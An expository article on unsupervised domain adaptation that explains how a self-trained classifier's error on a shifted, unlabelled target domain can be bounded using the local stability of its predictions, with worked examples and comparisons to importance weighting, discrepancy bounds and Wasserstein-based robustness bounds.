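# Bounding a self-trained classifier's error on a shifted domain by the local stability of its predictions

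## The problem: estimating error on a domain without labels

A classifier assigns each input, such as a photograph or a sound recording, one label from a fixed list. Its error rate is the probability that it mislabels a random input, which depends on the distribution the inputs are drawn from. Domain adaptation studies classifiers trained on inputs from one distribution, the source domain, and used on inputs from another, the target domain. In unsupervised domain adaptation, only the source inputs have labels.

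Write S and T for the two input distributions, g for a classifier and g⋆(x) for the true label of an input x. The quantity of interest is the target error,

err_T(g) = P_{x∼T}[g(x) ≠ g⋆(x)],

and the source error err_S(g) is the same probability under S. Estimating err_S(g) is routine: hold back some labelled source examples and count the mistakes. That count stops being a valid estimate once the distribution shifts, as Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, point out. The direct remedy is to label a random sample of target inputs. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample average strays from its mean, 738 labels fix the target error of a given classifier to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. A bound without labels is worth having where even that sample costs too much, or where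 the target changes faster than people can label it. *MAST* (2026), a method for detecting wildlife from sound, belongs to this setting: its labelled recordings and its unlabelled ones can differ in both time and site.

### Covariate shift and subpopulation shift

*Rethinking Distributional Matching Based Domain Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a classifier that has to tell vehicles from persons. Half of the source vehicles are cars and half are motorcycles, while the target vehicles are 10% cars and 90% motorcycles. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier trained on the source mistakes 2% of cars and 30% of motorcycles for persons. Its error on vehicles is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 30% = 16% in the source and 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 30% = 27.2% in the target. The classifier and the correct label of every picture stay the same, so the error rises only because the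 target has a larger share of motorcycles.

This is a subpopulation shift: each class consists of several groups, and the groups' shares or members differ between the domains. It is also a covariate shift, a broader category in which the distribution of inputs changes but the correct label for each input does not. A change of members is harder to deal with than a change of shares. In *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift*, Cai, Gao and colleagues (2021) imagine a class of dogs that contains poodles eating dog food in the source and Labradors eating meat in the target. The source then has no pictures of Labradors or of dogs eating meat, although the label is "dog" in both domains. *Can domain adaptation make object recognition work for everyone?* (2022)ashows that such shifts occur in real image collections. It clustered the images of each class, compared the clusters' shares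 across regions of the world, and found significantly higher subpopulation shift under geographical change.

### Self-training and the danger of copying

Self-training is one of the oldest ways to use unlabelled inputs. In its simplest form for two domains it runs as follows.

1. Train a classifier, the teacher, on the labelled source data.
2. Apply the teacher to the unlabelled target inputs and record its predictions. These are the pseudo-labels.
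3. Train a second classifier, the student, on the target inputs as if the pseudo-labels were true, often together with the labelled source data.
4. If desired, make the student the new teacher and repeat.

Nothing in these steps corrects a mistake. In the vehicle example the teacher takes 30% of the motorcycles for persons, and those pictures enter the student's training set marked "person". A student flexible enough to fit every pseudo-label reproduces them all. A short inequality makes the point general. If g_tc is the teacher and g the student, then

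|err_T(g) − err_T(g_tc)| ≤ P_{x∼T}[g(x) ≠ g_tc(x)],

because the two errors can differ only through inputs on which the two classifiers disagree. A student that matches its teacher closely is therefore about as bad as its teacher. To do better it has to disagree, and to disagree mostly where the teacher is wrong. The right-hand side needs no labels to measure, but the teacher's own target error does.

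Practitioners usually pseudo-label only part of the data at each round. In their survey *Self-Training*, Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022) note that labelling everything at once yields a classifier that performs identically to the first. The common rule is to keep the most confident predictions, on the theory that most mistakes lie near the boundary between classes. Repeated rounds also risk what the survey describes as a snowball effect, in which early wrong pseudo-labels produce later ones.

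The theory behind the confidence rule can fail under a shift. *Safe-Subspace Pseudo-Label Refinement for Source-Free Graph Domain Adaptation* (2026) discusses a theorem in which a source classifier is confidently wrong on a whole region of the target, where its error can approach 100%. The theorem concerns a highly structured kind of shift, so it does not show that self-training fails in general, but it does show that high confidence on target inputs is not enough reason to believe the labels.

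### Why no bound is free of assumptions

No method can guarantee a target error below one half from labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs alone. With two classes, two worlds could have identical source data and target inputs but opposite labels on every target input. Any method that uses only these data returns the same bound in both worlds. A classifier with target error e in the first world has target error 1 − e in the second, so a bound valid in both must be at least max(e, 1 − e), which is never below one half. A better guarantee requires an assumption that excludes one of the worlds.

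Covariate shift alone does not exclude either world. It fixes the labels only of inputs that occur in both domains, and two collections of photographs seldom contain the same image. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved that this problem remains even when the two input distributions are similar. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, restate one of their theorems: there are a source distribution and a similar target input distribution such that, for every method and every sample size, some labelling satisfies covariate shift but gives the method a target error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.

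Garg and colleagues show that the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier can be determined if and only if the source data, the target inputs and the assumptions on the shift leave only one possible target labelling. To see why a single labelling is necessary, suppose two remain and they differ on a set of inputs with positive probability. A classifier that agrees with the second labelling wherever they differ has a larger error under the first than under the second, and we cannot tell from the data which labelling is correct.

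An upper bound needs less than this. Several target labellings may remain possible, as long as the classifier's error is small under all of them. Any theorem that bounds the error without target labels can be read as using its conditions to rule out some of the labellings that fit the data, then bounding the worst error among those that remain.

Collecting more unlabelled inputs cannot rule out either of two worlds that are indistinguishable without target labels. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, reach the same conclusion for classifiers that return a set of plausible labels instead of one. If such a classifier must be reliable for every class in both worlds, its sets have to be larger than necessary in one of them, however many unlabelled inputs it has. They add that this does not rule out guarantees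 that assume covariate shift, a bounded density ratio or another stated link between the domains. Unlabelled target data can help when there is such a link. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, describe settings in which the required samples are large but can consist mostly of unlabelled target inputs.

The choice of link also matters, because two popular ones can contradict each other on the same data. Garg and colleagues show this with overlapping bell curves, but a version with a single feature is easier to check. Suppose each picture is either dark or light. In the source, classes 0 and 1 are equally common, and 80% of class 0 and 20% of class 1 are dark. In the target, 26% of the pictures are dark. The classifier always answers 0.

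Two explanations fit everything observed but give different errors. Under label shift, where the class proportions change but the appearance of each class does not, the only mix that gives 26% dark pictures is 10% class 0 and 90% class 1, and the classifier's error is 90%. Under covariate shift, 20% of dark pictures and 80% of light ones still belong to class 1, so the error is 0.26 × 20% + 0.74 × 80% = 64.4%.

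### Two older approaches

Importance weighting keeps the labelled source examples and counts each one in proportion to how much more common its input is in the target. With p_S and p_T for the two input densities,

err_T(g) = E_{x∼S}[(p_T(x) / p_S(x)) · 1{g(x) ≠ g⋆(x)}],

where 1{…} equals 1 if the classifier errs and 0 otherwise. In the vehicle class a car gets weight 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and a motorcycle 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and the weighted error comes out at the correct 27.2%. The formula needs covariate shift, and it needs the source to cover the target: wherever target inputs occur, source inputs must occur too. The Labradors eating meat have no counterpart in the source, so the weighted average omits them and whatever errors the classifier makes on them. Cai and colleagues judge that coverage of this kind rarely holds in practice.

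When the covariate shift assumption is false, weighting can do harm, and the available data don't show when it does. Redko and colleagues retell an example with inputs between 0 and 1 and classifiers that predict 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. The source inputs are spread evenly over the whole interval, with label 0 between 0.85 and 0.95 and label 1 elsewhere. The target inputs are spread evenly from 0.95 to 1. The best classifier for the source has its threshold at 0.85. It errs on 5% of the source and, if the target labels are 1 as in the source, on all of the target. Weighting moves the threshold to 1 and removes the target error. If the target labels are 0 instead, the source data and the target inputs are unchanged, but the unweighted classifier is right on every target input and weighting makes it wrong on all of them.

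Discrepancy bounds do without coverage. They compare the domains through the eyes of a model class H, the set of classifiers under consideration. The best-known bound comes from Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Leaving out the terms for finite samples, it reads, for every h in H,

err_T(h) ≤ err_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

Here ½ d(S, T) is the largest difference between source and target in how often two classifiers in H disagree, taken over all pairs. One can estimate it from unlabelled inputs. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any classifier in H achieves. Both terms are small if every pair of classifiers in H disagrees about equally often in the two domains and some classifier in H has low error on both.

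The problem is λ, which Redko and colleagues class as impossible to estimate without at least some target labels. It can be large even when everything observable looks favourable. For example, suppose source and target inputs alternate along a line at equal small steps, all source inputs have label 0, all target inputs have label 1, and the classifiers are again thresholds. The divergence d is then tiny, and each domain taken alone has a perfect threshold, yet λ is close to 1.

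This bound has inspired many training methods that push a network to represent the two domains identically. Li and colleagues explain how this can reduce accuracy on the target. Suppose vehicles make up half of the source but 70% of the target. If the representations match, a classifier that is perfect on the source labels half of the target inputs as vehicles, so its target accuracy is at most 80%. Matching the domains class by class has the same problem when the mix of subclasses differs. In the car and motorcycle example, the surplus target motorcycles have no source motorcycles to match and can end up represented among the persons.

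### The idea of local stability

A third approach replaces coverage and global similarity with a condition on small variations. Each input has a neighbourhood, a set of slight variations such as a small ball around it or the crops and recolourings of a photograph. Suppose that a classifier never changes its prediction between neighbours, and that neighbours always share a true label. Suppose also that a chain of inputs x₀, x₁, …, xₙ, each a neighbour of the one before, starts at a source input that the classifier labels correctly and ends in the target domain. The prediction and the true label both stay constant along the chain, so the classifier also labels xₙ correctly, and we can conclude this without any target labels.

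Real classifiers and data satisfy this only approximately, so the theorems use probabilities. They replace the two suppositions with the conditions that the instability R(g) is low and that few neighbours belong to different classes, which is called separation. R(g) is the probability that g changes its prediction somewhere in the neighbourhood of a random input. The theorems also replace individual chains with expansion, the condition that adding its neighbours to any small enough part of a class noticeably increases that part's probability.

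Wei, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, describe the effect as local consistency growing into consistency across a whole class. This can lead the student to correct its teacher's mistakes. If a motorcycle with the pseudo-label "person" has mostly neighbours with the pseudo-label "vehicle", a student that must treat neighbours alike cannot fit every pseudo-label, and it fits the most by overruling the odd one. Cai and colleagues allow even a teacher that is entirely wrong on the target, as long as it is informative on the source and each target group is connected to a source group of the same class.

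Stability alone proves nothing about accuracy, since a classifier that labels every input "person" has zero instability. The guarantee also needs the teacher's labels as a reference, and a condition on the true labels to exclude the second of the two worlds. If source and target inputs of one class are neighbours, flipping all the target labels creates neighbours with different labels, which separation allows only with small probability. If no source input has a target neighbour, the flip does not violate separation, and both worlds remain possible. Choosing the neighbourhood carefully does not always help. For the alternating points on a line, a radius shorter than the step gives no source point a target neighbour, and a longer radius makes points with opposite labels neighbours. Anyone can estimate R(g) from unlabelled inputs, but separation concerns the true labels on the target, so it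 needs support from knowledge of the task or from a few labels.

Deriving or checking such a bound therefore starts with choosing the neighbourhood, since every other quantity depends on it. The next steps are to measure how stable the classifier is over that neighbourhood, and then to check whether the data plausibly meet the separation and expansion conditions. Which theorem applies depends on whether the teacher is accurate on the target or only on the source. It makes sense to train the student only after these steps, with stability as part of its objective. The last step is to test for signs that an assumption has failed, for example by comparing the result with label-free estimates that rest on different assumptions.

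## Choosing the neighbourhood and measuring stability

Wei and colleagues attach two sets to every input: a smaller one over which the classifier should keep its prediction, and a wider one that determines which inputs count as neighbours. Let 𝒯 be a collection of augmentations, meaning changes such as crops or recolourings that should leave the label alone. It includes the option of changing nothing. The transformation set of x is

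B(x) = {x′ : ‖x′ − T(x)‖ ≤ ρ for some T in 𝒯},

which contains all points within distance ρ of some augmentation of x. The neighbourhood of x consists of the inputs whose transformation sets overlap with that of x:

N(x) = {x′ : B(x) ∩ B(x′) ≠ ∅}.

Without augmentations, B(x) is a ball of radius ρ and N(x) is a ball of radius 2ρ, because two balls of radius ρ meet exactly when their centres are at most 2ρ apart. Augmentations extend N(x) much further. With cropping, for example, two photographs whose pixels differ almost everywhere are neighbours if some crop of one lies within 2ρ of some crop of the other.

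Instability uses the smaller set:

R(g) = P_x[g(x′) ≠ g(x) for some x′ in B(x)].

Testing stability on the smaller transformation set is enough to constrain predictions across the wider neighbourhood. Suppose x and x′ are neighbours and both are stable. Because they are neighbours, their transformation sets share some point z. Because both are stable, the classifier g gives z the same label as x and x′, so g(x) = g(x′). Two neighbours can therefore receive different predictions only if at least one is unstable.

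R(g) counts a change of prediction at any point of B(x), including an image that no camera would produce. Wei and colleagues note that when ρ is much smaller than the typical size of an input, the probability that a real input falls in B(x) is exponentially small in the number of dimensions. A dataset will therefore usually contain no close neighbours of a given photograph, so a program has to generate them.

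### Which variations to include

Enlarging B(x) can raise R(g) but cannot lower it, because the prediction has more places to change. It also creates more neighbours, which helps connect the parts of a class but makes neighbours more likely to belong to different classes.

Small balls in input space are the easiest neighbourhoods to analyse. Their size is a single number, the radius ρ. Gradient methods can search them, and most certification methods can handle them. If ρ is small enough, the true label is unlikely to change inside the ball. But small balls connect few inputs. In pixel space, a small ball around a photograph of a motorcycle contains slightly noisy copies of that photograph and no photographs of other motorcycles, so source and target inputs may remain unconnected.

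Augmentations connect more, but someone has to choose ones that preserve the label, and these depend on the data. For example, a photograph of a dog keeps its label when mirrored, but a mirrored digit often has no correct label. Ng, Hulkund and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Neighborhood Invariance*, ranked classifiers by their stability under various transformations and compared this ranking with the ranking by accuracy. A rank correlation of 1 means that the two orders are identical, and −1 that they are reversed. On images of digits, the correlation was 0.667 when the transformation shifted the image sideways or vertically, but −0.316 when it flipped and cropped the image. On photographs from the ImageNet family of datasets, flipping and cropping gave a higher correlation than shifting, 0.691 against 0.604.

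Ng and colleagues propose a check that needs no labels and compares the entropy of the classifier's output, a measure of how undecided the prediction is, before and after the transformation. On the digits, most transformations worked about equally well until they raised entropy by about 0.1 on average. Beyond that, the stability score stopped tracking accuracy. The check can reveal transformations that make images unreadable, but it can miss one that turns an image of one class into a clear image of another, as when a half-turn makes a 6 into a 9.

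Neighbours can also be defined by the distance between learned features. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, allow any symmetric definition of neighbours. One of their examples is the set of inputs with ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ ρ, where φ, typically a neural network, maps each input to a vector of features. Two different photographs of motorcycles can then be neighbours, and a search through the dataset may find such pairs. But if φ comes from the classifier itself, the measurement risks being circular, because inputs with similar features get the same prediction almost automatically. For example, if the network places the target motorcycles among the source persons, R(g) can still be small because the classifier labels the whole cluster "person", but many neighbours have different true labels, so separation fails. Features from a network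 trained on other data and for another purpose reduce this risk, although they can also mix up the classes.

In their experiment on film reviews, Lang and colleagues define the neighbours of a review as the texts that a pretrained paraphrase model can generate from it. The teacher labelled reviews by counting the words "horrible" and "incredible", so the researchers found neighbours it could not label by preventing the paraphrase model from generating either word.

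How much a text can be reworded without changing its label depends on the task. Ng and colleagues point out that changing one word can make two agreeing sentences contradict each other, but turning a five-star review into a one-star review takes many changes. They also corrupted part of each review and reconstructed it, and found that the rank correlation between stability and accuracy rose and then fell as the corrupted share of the text increased from 5% to 85%. Very weak changes do little to distinguish classifiers, and very strong ones destroy the content that determines the label.

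### Worst-case and average-case stability

R(g) measures worst-case stability: a single deviating point in B(x) makes x unstable. Average-case stability asks only that most inputs get the same prediction as most of their neighbours. Let

d(x) = P_{x′}[g(x′) ≠ g(x)]

be the share of neighbours that disagree with x, where x′ is a random neighbour of x. Let v = E_x[d(x)] be the average of this share over all inputs.

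A small v implies that few inputs have a large share of disagreeing neighbours. The proof is Markov's inequality. For any η above 0,

v = E[d(x)] ≥ E[d(x) · 1{d(x) > η}] ≥ η · P[d(x) > η].

The first inequality drops the inputs with d(x) at or below η, which cannot increase the average because d(x) is never negative. The second replaces d(x) by η for the inputs that remain. Dividing by η gives

P[d(x) > η] ≤ v/η.

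With v = 0.02 and η = 0.2, at most 0.02/0.2 = 10% of inputs disagree with more than a fifth of their neighbours. The limit weakens as η gets smaller, rising to 40% at η = 0.05 and to 100%, which is no information, at η = 0.02. No better limit follows from v alone, because v can be 0.02 when just under 10% of inputs disagree with just over 20% of their neighbours and the rest disagree with none.

This conversion cannot establish worst-case stability, which would require η = 0. For example, if the classifier's prediction for every input changes on exactly 2% of the points in its transformation set, then v = 0.02 but R(g) = 1. R(g) does bound v from above if the random neighbour comes from B(x), because d(x) is 0 at stable points and at most 1 elsewhere.

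The difference matters for ordinary neural networks because a few small changes to an input can alter the prediction even when nearly all others leave it the same. Lang and colleagues prove bounds that allow such changes around every input, but they assume a stronger form of expansion.

### Estimating instability from unlabelled inputs

One can estimate R(g) by drawing a random sample of unlabelled inputs not used in training and computing the share for which g changes its prediction somewhere in B(x). If B(x) is a short list, such as an image and its rotations by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, one can check for a change by running g on every member, but most transformation sets are far too large for that.

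Searching for a label change gives a lower estimate of instability, because any change found proves that the input is unstable, but a search can miss changes that exist. The simplest search tries random members of B(x). If 1% of them change the prediction, ten random tries miss all of them with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, and a hundred tries with probability 37%. A gradient search does better by moving the input step by step in the direction that most favours another label, and returning it to the edge of the ball whenever it leaves. Wei and colleagues observe that a low R(g) amounts to consistency under adversarial examples, so the methods for finding such examples apply.

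Certified methods give an upper estimate of R(g) because they count every uncertified input as unstable. In one such method, suppose the difference between any two class scores changes by at most L for each unit of distance moved in input space, and the predicted class leads every other class by at least m at x. The lead is then at least m − Lρ everywhere within distance ρ of x, so the prediction cannot change there if m > Lρ. With L = 10 and ρ = 0.2, this certifies every input whose lead exceeds 2. An input with a lead of 1.5 gets no certificate but may still be stable, so the estimate can be much too high. If 𝒯 contains augmentations, the certificate must also cover the ball around each augmented input and show that the prediction there equals g(x). Another method, randomised smoothing, certifies a classifier that takes a majority vote of g's predictions on noisy copies of the input. An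 error bound that uses this certificate applies to the voting classifier, not to g.

A valid error bound needs the upper estimate. The bounds grow with R(g), so a value that is too low can produce a limit below the true error. The estimate also needs an allowance for the random choice of inputs. By Hoeffding's inequality, if a share u of n sampled inputs is uncertified, then with probability at least 1 − δ

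R(g) ≤ u + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the allowance is 1.2 percentage points. Suppose a search finds label changes for 3% of the inputs and certification fails for 11%. The lower limit on R(g) is 1.8% and the upper limit is 12.2%, each with 95% confidence. An error bound has to use the upper limit. A larger sample would shrink the allowance but not the gap between 3% and 11%, which only a better search or a better certificate can close.

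Average-case stability is much easier to measure. One random neighbour per input is enough, because the expected share of inputs whose prediction differs from their neighbour's is exactly v. If the predictions differ for 77 of 10,000 inputs, v is at most 0.77% + 1.23% = 2% with 95% confidence, and the Markov conversion then gives the 10% computed above. The random neighbours must come from the distribution assumed in the theorem. Lang and colleagues draw them from the data distribution restricted to N(x), whereas an augmentation program draws them according to its own settings, so an estimate made with the program can differ from the v in the theorem.

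### Stability as a predictor of accuracy

Two large studies tested how closely stability follows accuracy when the data shift. Ng and colleagues trained or collected 4,644 models and tested them on more than 100 pairs of training and test domains. For each test input, they generated ten transformed versions, added the original, and recorded the share of these eleven points that fell into the most common predicted class. They call the average of this share neighbourhood invariance. It is a slightly lenient form of average-case stability, because the most common class contains at least as many of the eleven points as the class predicted for the original input.

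The comparison method, from Garg and colleagues, sets a confidence threshold on labelled source data and estimates target accuracy as the share of target predictions with confidence above that threshold. The table gives results for RandAugment, a random mix of image transformations, and for the text transformation that corrupts and reconstructs a passage. The text results are for RoBERTa, a pretrained language model.

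| Test data | Stability: R² of linear fit | Stability: rank correlation | Stability: mean error of predicted accuracy (points) | Confidence threshold: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted ImageNet sets | 0.709 | 0.724 | 11.9 | 0.691 |
| ImageNet-A (adversarially selected photographs) | 0.577 | 0.586 | 31.2 | 0.190 |
| CIFAR-10 and related sets | 0.899 | 0.768 | 3.1 | 0.544 |
| Digits and house numbers | 0.764 | 0.642 | 5.3 | 0.682 |
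| Product reviews | 0.972 | 0.832 | 1.3 | 0.722 |
| Sentence pairs | 0.933 | 0.750 | 1.2 | 0.581 |

Ignoring ties, a rank correlation of 0.724 means that the more stable of two models is also the more accurate in about 86% of pairs, so the score is useful for choosing between models. Predicting the accuracy itself is harder. The errors on the ImageNet sets are large, and the linear fit that Ng and colleagues describe uses the accuracies of other models on the same test domain. Although a stability score can be computed without target labels, converting it into an accuracy this way requires them.

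The relationship also weakens with distance from the source. In an artificial task on a 16-dimensional sphere, Ng and colleagues trained 200 small networks near one pole and tested them at increasing distances. The rank correlation was high near the training data, close to zero an eighth of the way around the sphere, and negative beyond that. The confidence method showed almost the same pattern. On clinical notes, which are far from the ordinary English of the training data, the best transformation still achieved 0.540 for RoBERTa but only 0.247 for small convolutional networks. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) attributes this kind of unreliability to existing label-free estimates taking all their evidence from the model under evaluation, whose predictions become biased under a shift. Its method adds evidence from a separate foundation model.

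*On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization* (Deng, Gould and Zheng, 2022) tested 150 ImageNet models on eight datasets and 90 models on CIFAR-10 and two variants of it. Its score compares a classifier's predictions on an image and a transformed copy. The score is 0 if the predicted labels differ, and otherwise √(p·p′), where p and p′ are the classifier's confidences in the two predictions. For quarter-turn rotations, the linear correlation with accuracy on a logit scale exceeded 0.915 on the main ImageNet sets, and Spearman's rank correlation, which is not directly comparable with the Kendall values in the table, exceeded 0.875. On two very hard sets, where 83 of the models had accuracies below 20%, the linear correlation still exceeded 0.88.

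These figures depend partly on confidence, which R(g) does not use. When Deng and colleagues counted only whether the two labels agreed, the correlation on shifted data was weaker. They also tested each of three networks across many corrupted versions of ImageNet and found correlations above 0.93 for all three. This is closer to judging one classifier on a new domain, but blur and noise added to familiar photographs are a narrow range of shifts, and the study did not include geographical ones.

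If a student's training rewards stability, the relationship between its stability and its error may change. Ng and colleagues found little effect in small image models. When they measured stability under flips and crops, the rank correlation was 0.608 for models trained with those augmentations and 0.620 for models trained without them. Deng and colleagues, however, found that ResNet-50 networks trained with strong augmentation departed from the general trend on ImageNet-A.

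A correlation across models, however high, does not bound the error of any one of them. If a two-class classifier has an error of 3%, swapping its predicted labels everywhere raises the error to 97%. Its predictions still change at the same points, so R(g), v and both studies' scores stay the same. The models in the two studies were trained mostly on correct labels, so such a classifier is unlikely to be among them. A student trained on pseudo-labels has no guarantee that most of its labels are correct, and it can reproduce its teacher's mistakes while its predictions remain perfectly stable.

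## When the target is close to the source or reached in small steps

The simplest bound needs neither a teacher nor expansion. Suppose we can pair every source input x with a target input x′ so that the two have the same true label and lie within distance ρ of each other. Formally, a pairing is a way of drawing x and x′ together such that x alone follows S and x′ alone follows T. Let R_S(g) be the instability of g on the source, with balls of radius ρ as neighbourhoods. Then

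err_T(g) ≤ err_S(g) + R_S(g).

This holds because whenever g mislabels x′, the paired source input x is mislabelled or unstable. If g labels x correctly, then g(x) = g⋆(x) = g⋆(x′) ≠ g(x′), so the prediction changes between x and x′ and x is unstable. The probability of a mistake on the target is therefore at most the probability that x is mislabelled plus the probability that x is unstable.

A classifier with a source error of 5% that is unstable on 12% of source inputs thus has a target error of at most 17%. If 3% of source inputs are both misclassified and unstable, the sum counts them twice, and correcting for this lowers the bound to 14%. Because the source data are labelled, one can directly count the held-out source inputs that are misclassified or unstable, using the upper estimate of instability.

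The hardest requirement to meet is that paired inputs have the same true label. It implies that each class makes up the same fraction of both domains, since otherwise some inputs would have no partner of their own class. If a fraction ν of the pairs have different labels, the proof still works with ν added to the bound, but ν cannot be determined from unlabelled inputs. In the earlier example of alternating points on a line, ν is 1 however small the steps are. The pairing therefore has to come from knowledge of how the target arises. For example, if a new camera adds noise of size at most ρ to what the old one would have recorded, each pair consists of two recordings of the same scene, but there is no such pairing for photographs of other motorcycles in another country.

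### Average distances

Few shifts keep every pair within a small radius. Suppose instead that the average distance between paired inputs is w. By Markov's inequality, at most a share w/ρ of the pairs are more than ρ apart, and in the worst case g errs on the target input of all of them. This gives

err_T(g) ≤ err_S(g) + R_S(g) + w/ρ.

The radius is now a free choice. A larger one reduces w/ρ but raises R_S(g). Suppose the source error is 5%, w = 0.01, and 3%, 6% and 12% of source inputs are unstable within radii of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. The three limits are then 28%, 21% and 22%, so the middle radius is best. Choosing the best of several radii after measuring instability at each requires confidence limits that hold for all of them at once. One way to get these is to divide the permitted failure probability δ among the radii.

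The Wasserstein distance is the standard name for the smallest such average. For two distributions P and Q and a number p ≥ 1,

W_p(P, Q) = (inf E[‖x − x′‖^p])^{1/p},

where the infimum runs over all pairings of P with Q. W₁ is the smallest possible average distance. W_∞, the limit as p grows, is essentially the smallest radius within which one can pair everything. Suppose all source inputs sit at one point, and so do 99% of target inputs, while the remaining 1% lie 10 units away. Then W₁ = 0.1, W₂ = 1 and W_∞ = 10. A few outliers can thus make W_∞ useless while W₁ stays small.

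Markov's inequality also applies to the p-th power of the distance, which changes the extra term to (W_p/ρ)^p. With W₂ = 0.02 and ρ = 0.2, this term is 1%. In all these bounds, the infimum must be taken over pairings that preserve the label. Without this restriction the distance can only be smaller, so a distance computed from unlabelled inputs is a lower limit on the distance required in the bound.

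### Earlier bounds based on robustness

The idea that nearby inputs should have similar losses is older than its use for shifted domains. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, used it to compare a model's training loss with its expected loss on new data from the same distribution. They divide the space of labelled examples into K cells, chosen without looking at the training set. An algorithm is (K, ε)-robust if the trained model's loss on a training example differs by at most ε from its loss on any other example in the same cell. For losses between 0 and M and n independent training examples, with probability at least 1 − δ,

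|expected loss − training loss| ≤ ε + M√((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n).

The ε covers differences within cells, and the square root covers the difference between each cell's share of the sample and its true probability. If predictions never change within some distance of a training input, ε is zero when each cell is smaller than that distance and contains only one label. The difficulty is that the square root grows with the number of cells. With n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and M = 1, it is 0.12 for 100 cells and 0.37 for 1,000, and splitting each of just 20 features in half produces about a million cells.

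Mansour and Schain extended the approach to shifted domains with a condition called λ-shift, which limits how much the label proportions within a cell may change. If a label has share p among the source examples in a cell and share q among the target examples there, the condition is

(1 − λ)p ≤ q ≤ p + λ(1 − p).

At λ = 0 the proportions stay the same, and at λ = 1 anything can happen. For a classifier that makes a single prediction per cell, a bound follows directly. If its source error in cell i is e_i, the label it predicts has source share 1 − e_i and hence target share at least (1 − λ)(1 − e_i), so

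err_T(g) ≤ Σ_i T(cell i) · [e_i + λ(1 − e_i)].

With e_i = 5% everywhere and λ = 0.1, the limit is 14.5%. Unlabelled target inputs are enough to estimate the weights T(cell i), but the source needs labelled examples in every cell that the target occupies. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) describes λ-shift as less strict than the assumption behind importance weighting. Redko and colleagues' overview lists Mansour and Schain's result among those without a term that is impossible to estimate. But the value of λ is an assumption about target labels, and someone has to supply it.

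Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, connect robustness to Wasserstein distance. Let f(x) be the model's expected loss at input x. A model is input-robust with radius r and level ε if

E[sup_{‖u‖≤r} |f(x + u) − f(x)|] ≤ ε.

Suppose this holds on the training inputs with radius 2r, measuring size by the largest change in any coordinate. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the worst expected loss over all distributions within W_∞ distance r of the source differs from the training loss by at most

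ε + M√(((2d)^{2D/r² + 1} ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n),

where d is the number of input coordinates and D is the diameter of the data, adding up the differences over coordinates. Their version for W₂ requires robustness over the larger radius 2r/ε and replaces the first term by (M + 1)ε. The larger radius makes room for pairs that are unusually far apart, as the choice of ρ does in the pairing bound.

Neither version depends on the size of the model, but the square root can be very large. Even if 2D/r² were only 1, bringing it below M, the largest possible loss, would take more than 1.7 million training examples for images of 784 pixels. The pairing bound avoids this term because it concerns one fixed classifier tested on held-out source data, for which Hoeffding's inequality is enough. Yi and colleagues also note that their bounds become vacuous for large shifts, such as from photographs to cartoons.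 A smaller ε lowers the bound, but the more robust of two models does not always have the lower target error.

### Splitting a large shift into steps

When the target lies beyond the radius within which the classifier is stable, data from in between may still help. Cameras age and styles of dress change slowly, so unlabelled inputs from the intervening years are often available. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) proposed and analysed gradual self-training, which uses these inputs in order. The source classifier is the first teacher, and each student becomes the teacher for the next domain, up to the target.

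Their main analysis uses two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, and linear scores s(x) = w·x + b with ‖w‖ ≤ L. The predicted label is the sign of the score. Moving an input by one unit changes its score by at most L. Training minimises the ramp loss, which is 0 if y·s(x) ≥ 1, 1 if y·s(x) ≤ 0, and 1 − y·s(x) in between. An input with zero loss is therefore at least 1/L from the decision boundary, and this distance is called the margin.

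The theorem makes four assumptions:

- Class shares stay constant.
- Within each class, the W_∞ distance between consecutive domains is at most ρ, which is smaller than the margin 1/L.
- Every domain has some linear classifier with ramp loss at most α⋆, though not necessarily the same one each time.
- The inputs are not too large on average.

An example shows why the intermediate data matter. In the source, the positive class is at (1, 1) and the negative class at (−1, −1). They move to (1, 1/3) and (−1, −1/3) in the intermediate domain, then to (1, −1/3) and (−1, 1/3) in the target. Each step is 2/3 long, which is less than the margin of 1 when L = 1. A source classifier that uses only the second coordinate is right on every source input and wrong on every target input. Self-training directly on the target does not help, because all of this classifier's pseudo-labels there are wrong.

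But the same classifier labels everything in the intermediate domain correctly. To have zero ramp loss there, its student must score at least 1 on (1, 1/3) with weights of length at most 1, so it must rely mainly on the first coordinate. Every such student also classifies the whole target correctly.

Kumar and colleagues analyze how a teacher's existing errors carry through one step. Let a be the teacher's ramp loss on the old domain.

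1. An input can cross the boundary during the shift only if y·s(x) was at most ρL beforehand, and such an input had a loss of at least 1 − ρL. By Markov's inequality, the teacher mislabels at most a share β = a/(1 − ρL) of the new domain. This is the pairing argument again, with the ramp loss covering both mislabelled and unstable inputs.
2. Because the ramp loss lies between 0 and 1, replacing true labels by pseudo-labels changes any classifier's average loss by at most β. The best classifier for the new domain therefore has a loss of at most α⋆ + β on the pseudo-labels, and with unlimited data the student does at least as well.
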